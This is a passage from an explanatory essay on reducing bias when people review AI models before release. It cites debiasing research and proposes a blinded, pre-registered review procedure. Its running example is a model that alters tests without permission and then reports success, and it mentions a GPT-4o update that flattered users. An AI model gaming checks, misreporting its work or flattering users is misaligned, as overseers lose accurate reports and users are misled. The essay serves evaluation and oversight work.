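The result for practising lawyers is more discouraging. They were overconfident by about seven percentage points on average, and the study was large enough to rule out a reduction of more than about four points from giving reasons first. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people who are more invested in a real case may resist correction more. Some lawyers did little of the exercise, and of the 212 asked to give reasons first, 18 gave none. The lawyers had also chosen their own goals before listing reasons, so some may already have allowed for weaknesses in their cases by choosing a modest goal.

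Developers who have spent months on a model are more like these lawyers than like students who have just been given a role. Anthropic and DeepMind both listed doubts about their conclusions on risk, then kept those conclusions. They may have been right to, but listing doubts is poor evidence that they gave those doubts enough weight.

A premortem is a related exercise in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. Studies of premortems have mostly measured how many reasons people think of or how confident they feel, not whether their forecasts become more accurate. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which imagining pessimistic scenarios did not reduce people's unwarranted optimism. A premortem may still help a team choose tests, since a team that imagines customers discovering false reports might think to test longer tasks.

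### Accountability and training

Having to justify a judgment can improve it, but only under certain conditions. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said.

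The software team's meeting has the wrong kind of audience, because everyone knows the executives want to launch in five days. An outside evaluator such as METR is better informed and cares more about accuracy, though staff may guess that it favors caution. The timing is easier to improve, because a company could tell reviewers before they open the first transcript that an outsider will question them about how they reached their verdicts.

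Training also has some support, although simply telling people about a bias had no effect in the motorcycle case. In a study by Morewedge and colleagues (2015), people spent a single session either watching a video or playing a computer game that gave them feedback on the biased decisions they made while playing. Both reduced several biases, including confirmation bias, though the game generally worked better, and some of the benefit lasted at least two months.

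Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then tested the training on graduate students who didn't know that anyone was measuring their bias. The students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch Challenger, and their course schedules determined whether they trained before or after it. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their initial hypothesis. This is encouraging because the case resembles a decision to release an AI system. But some of the same researchers ran both studies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

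### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who sincerely disagreed led others to produce more and better solutions than appointed devil's advocates did. One likely reason is that people can dismiss an appointed critic as playing a part. They may even become more confident because they feel they have heard the other side.

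The experiment measured the ideas people produced, not whether they reached the right verdict, so it doesn't show that appointed critics are useless. The reviewers who deliberately argued that Gemini was unsafe raised ten doubts that DeepMind had not noted. A group can assign someone to find flaws, but it may take those flaws less seriously than if a colleague believed they were serious.

A company can't make someone a sincere dissenter by assigning them the role, but it can preserve the dissent that already exists. If OpenAI's expert testers had each written down a verdict and a reason before seeing the A/B results for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, managers would have had to answer specific objections.

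### Honesty pledges and moral reminders

In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Their evidence included a field experiment in which car insurance customers reported their mileage. Moving the signature was attractive because it cost almost nothing.

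In 2020, the original researchers and two others reported that they had repeatedly failed to find the effect in new experiments. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

Trying to recall the Ten Commandments also failed to reduce cheating when Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication in many laboratories. In the original experiment, published in 2008, students who did this before reporting their own test scores seemed to cheat less. The failed replication is a reason for caution about the finding that an advertisement about helping children made people lie less about imaginary money, since the advertisement was also a brief moral prompt.

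Even a pledge that worked would be the wrong remedy for much of the bias in model evaluation, because pledges are meant to stop people from saying things they know are false. The engineer could honestly sign one at the top of the release form and still write that the instructions were ambiguous, because he believes they were.

### People checking an AI system's answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran the closest direct test of debiasing people who oversee AI, in *Confirmation bias*. Participants judged an AI model's answers while knowing that the model was usually right.

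In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned an older OpenAI model and could change their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was correct on three of the four. Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers, which is a form of considering the opposite.

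Participants were correct 71% of the time after talking to the model, but would have reached 75% by always accepting its answer. Reading both arguments did not reliably help overall, but it did make people more accurate when the model was wrong, and those cases matter most in a safety review. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall.

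In the second study, 106 freelancers judged 48 answers each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model whose answer they were judging. Those with the list were correct 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

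These participants were not developers and had no stake in the model, so the studies provide little evidence about self-serving judgment. They also judged facts about law, medicine and language, not a model's motives. But Recchia and colleagues point out that professional evaluators may assume a model is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. The software team has good reason to expect its model to be honest, and spending more hours on the four transcripts could make it more confident in an innocent explanation.

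The researchers also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study of people working with AI models. They concluded that people had probably contributed knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

### A release review for the software team

The software team could combine several of these methods. Months before the launch, and before anyone runs the 200 test tasks, the company could decide that three or more confirmed false reports will block the release. A false report would count as confirmed if at least three of five reviewers found that the model altered a check without permission and then reported success. Reviewers would not have to judge whether the model intended to deceive.

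The company can calculate how often its rule will give the wrong result. A model that gives false reports in 3% of tasks would still pass about 6% of the time, and one that gives them in 0.5% of tasks would fail about 8% of the time. If the company finds those error rates unacceptable, it can run more tasks or choose a different limit before anyone knows which result would suit them.

After the tests, someone outside the team collects every transcript in which a check changed, plus a random sample of the others. That person removes the model and company names, then mixes in transcripts from other models, including ten with known false reports and ten known to be sound. None of the five reviewers helped build the model, and they learn at the start that an outsider will later question them about their reasoning.

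Each reviewer works alone. They read a transcript with its task instructions and record a verdict. Whether the verdict is reassuring or alarming, they also write down the best reason it might be wrong. They read the engineer's explanation only after this, and then record a second verdict. Both verdicts stay on file, but the second is final.

Suppose a majority of the reviewers initially confirms all four altered checks as false reports. The engineer then persuades them, by explaining the case, that one set of instructions did permit the change. Three confirmed reports remain, and the release stops. The engineer's knowledge has affected the result, but he has had to persuade people who had already recorded their own views.

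The five reviewers discuss the transcripts after filing their verdicts. If each has an independent 30% chance of noticing a subtle sign of some other fault, there is an 83% chance that at least one will write it down. If they talk first and everyone defers to the first speaker, that chance could fall to 30%.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the blocking result in advance | Positive results are rarer in registered trials and reports, in comparisons that were not randomized | That it improves release decisions |
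| Hide the model's identity | Irrelevant information changes forensic examiners' judgments | That hiding a model's name makes human reviewers more accurate |
| Tell reviewers they must explain their reasoning | Accountability can improve thinking under the right conditions | That reviewers won't guess which verdict the outsider prefers |
| Write down why the verdict might be wrong | Works for students' predictions; failed with lawyers' real cases | That it works for reviewers with no stake in the model |
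| Judge before hearing the explanation | People form biased views more easily than they change existing ones | That the order matters as much for transcripts |
| Record verdicts before discussion | Sincere dissent improves a group's ideas | That written verdicts preserve dissent in a release meeting |

The company can measure part of this itself by using the transcripts with known answers, much as researchers do in auditing games. If the reviewers catch only six of the ten known false reports, the new model probably made more false reports than the three they confirmed. If they also flag several of the ten sound transcripts, they may be biased towards finding problems.

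The company could test the whole procedure by giving the same transcripts to a second group that knows the model's name and talks before voting. If the second group misses more of the known false reports than the first, the procedure is worth the extra work. Neither group could correct a poor choice of test tasks, so the company would also need people outside the team to help choose the tasks.
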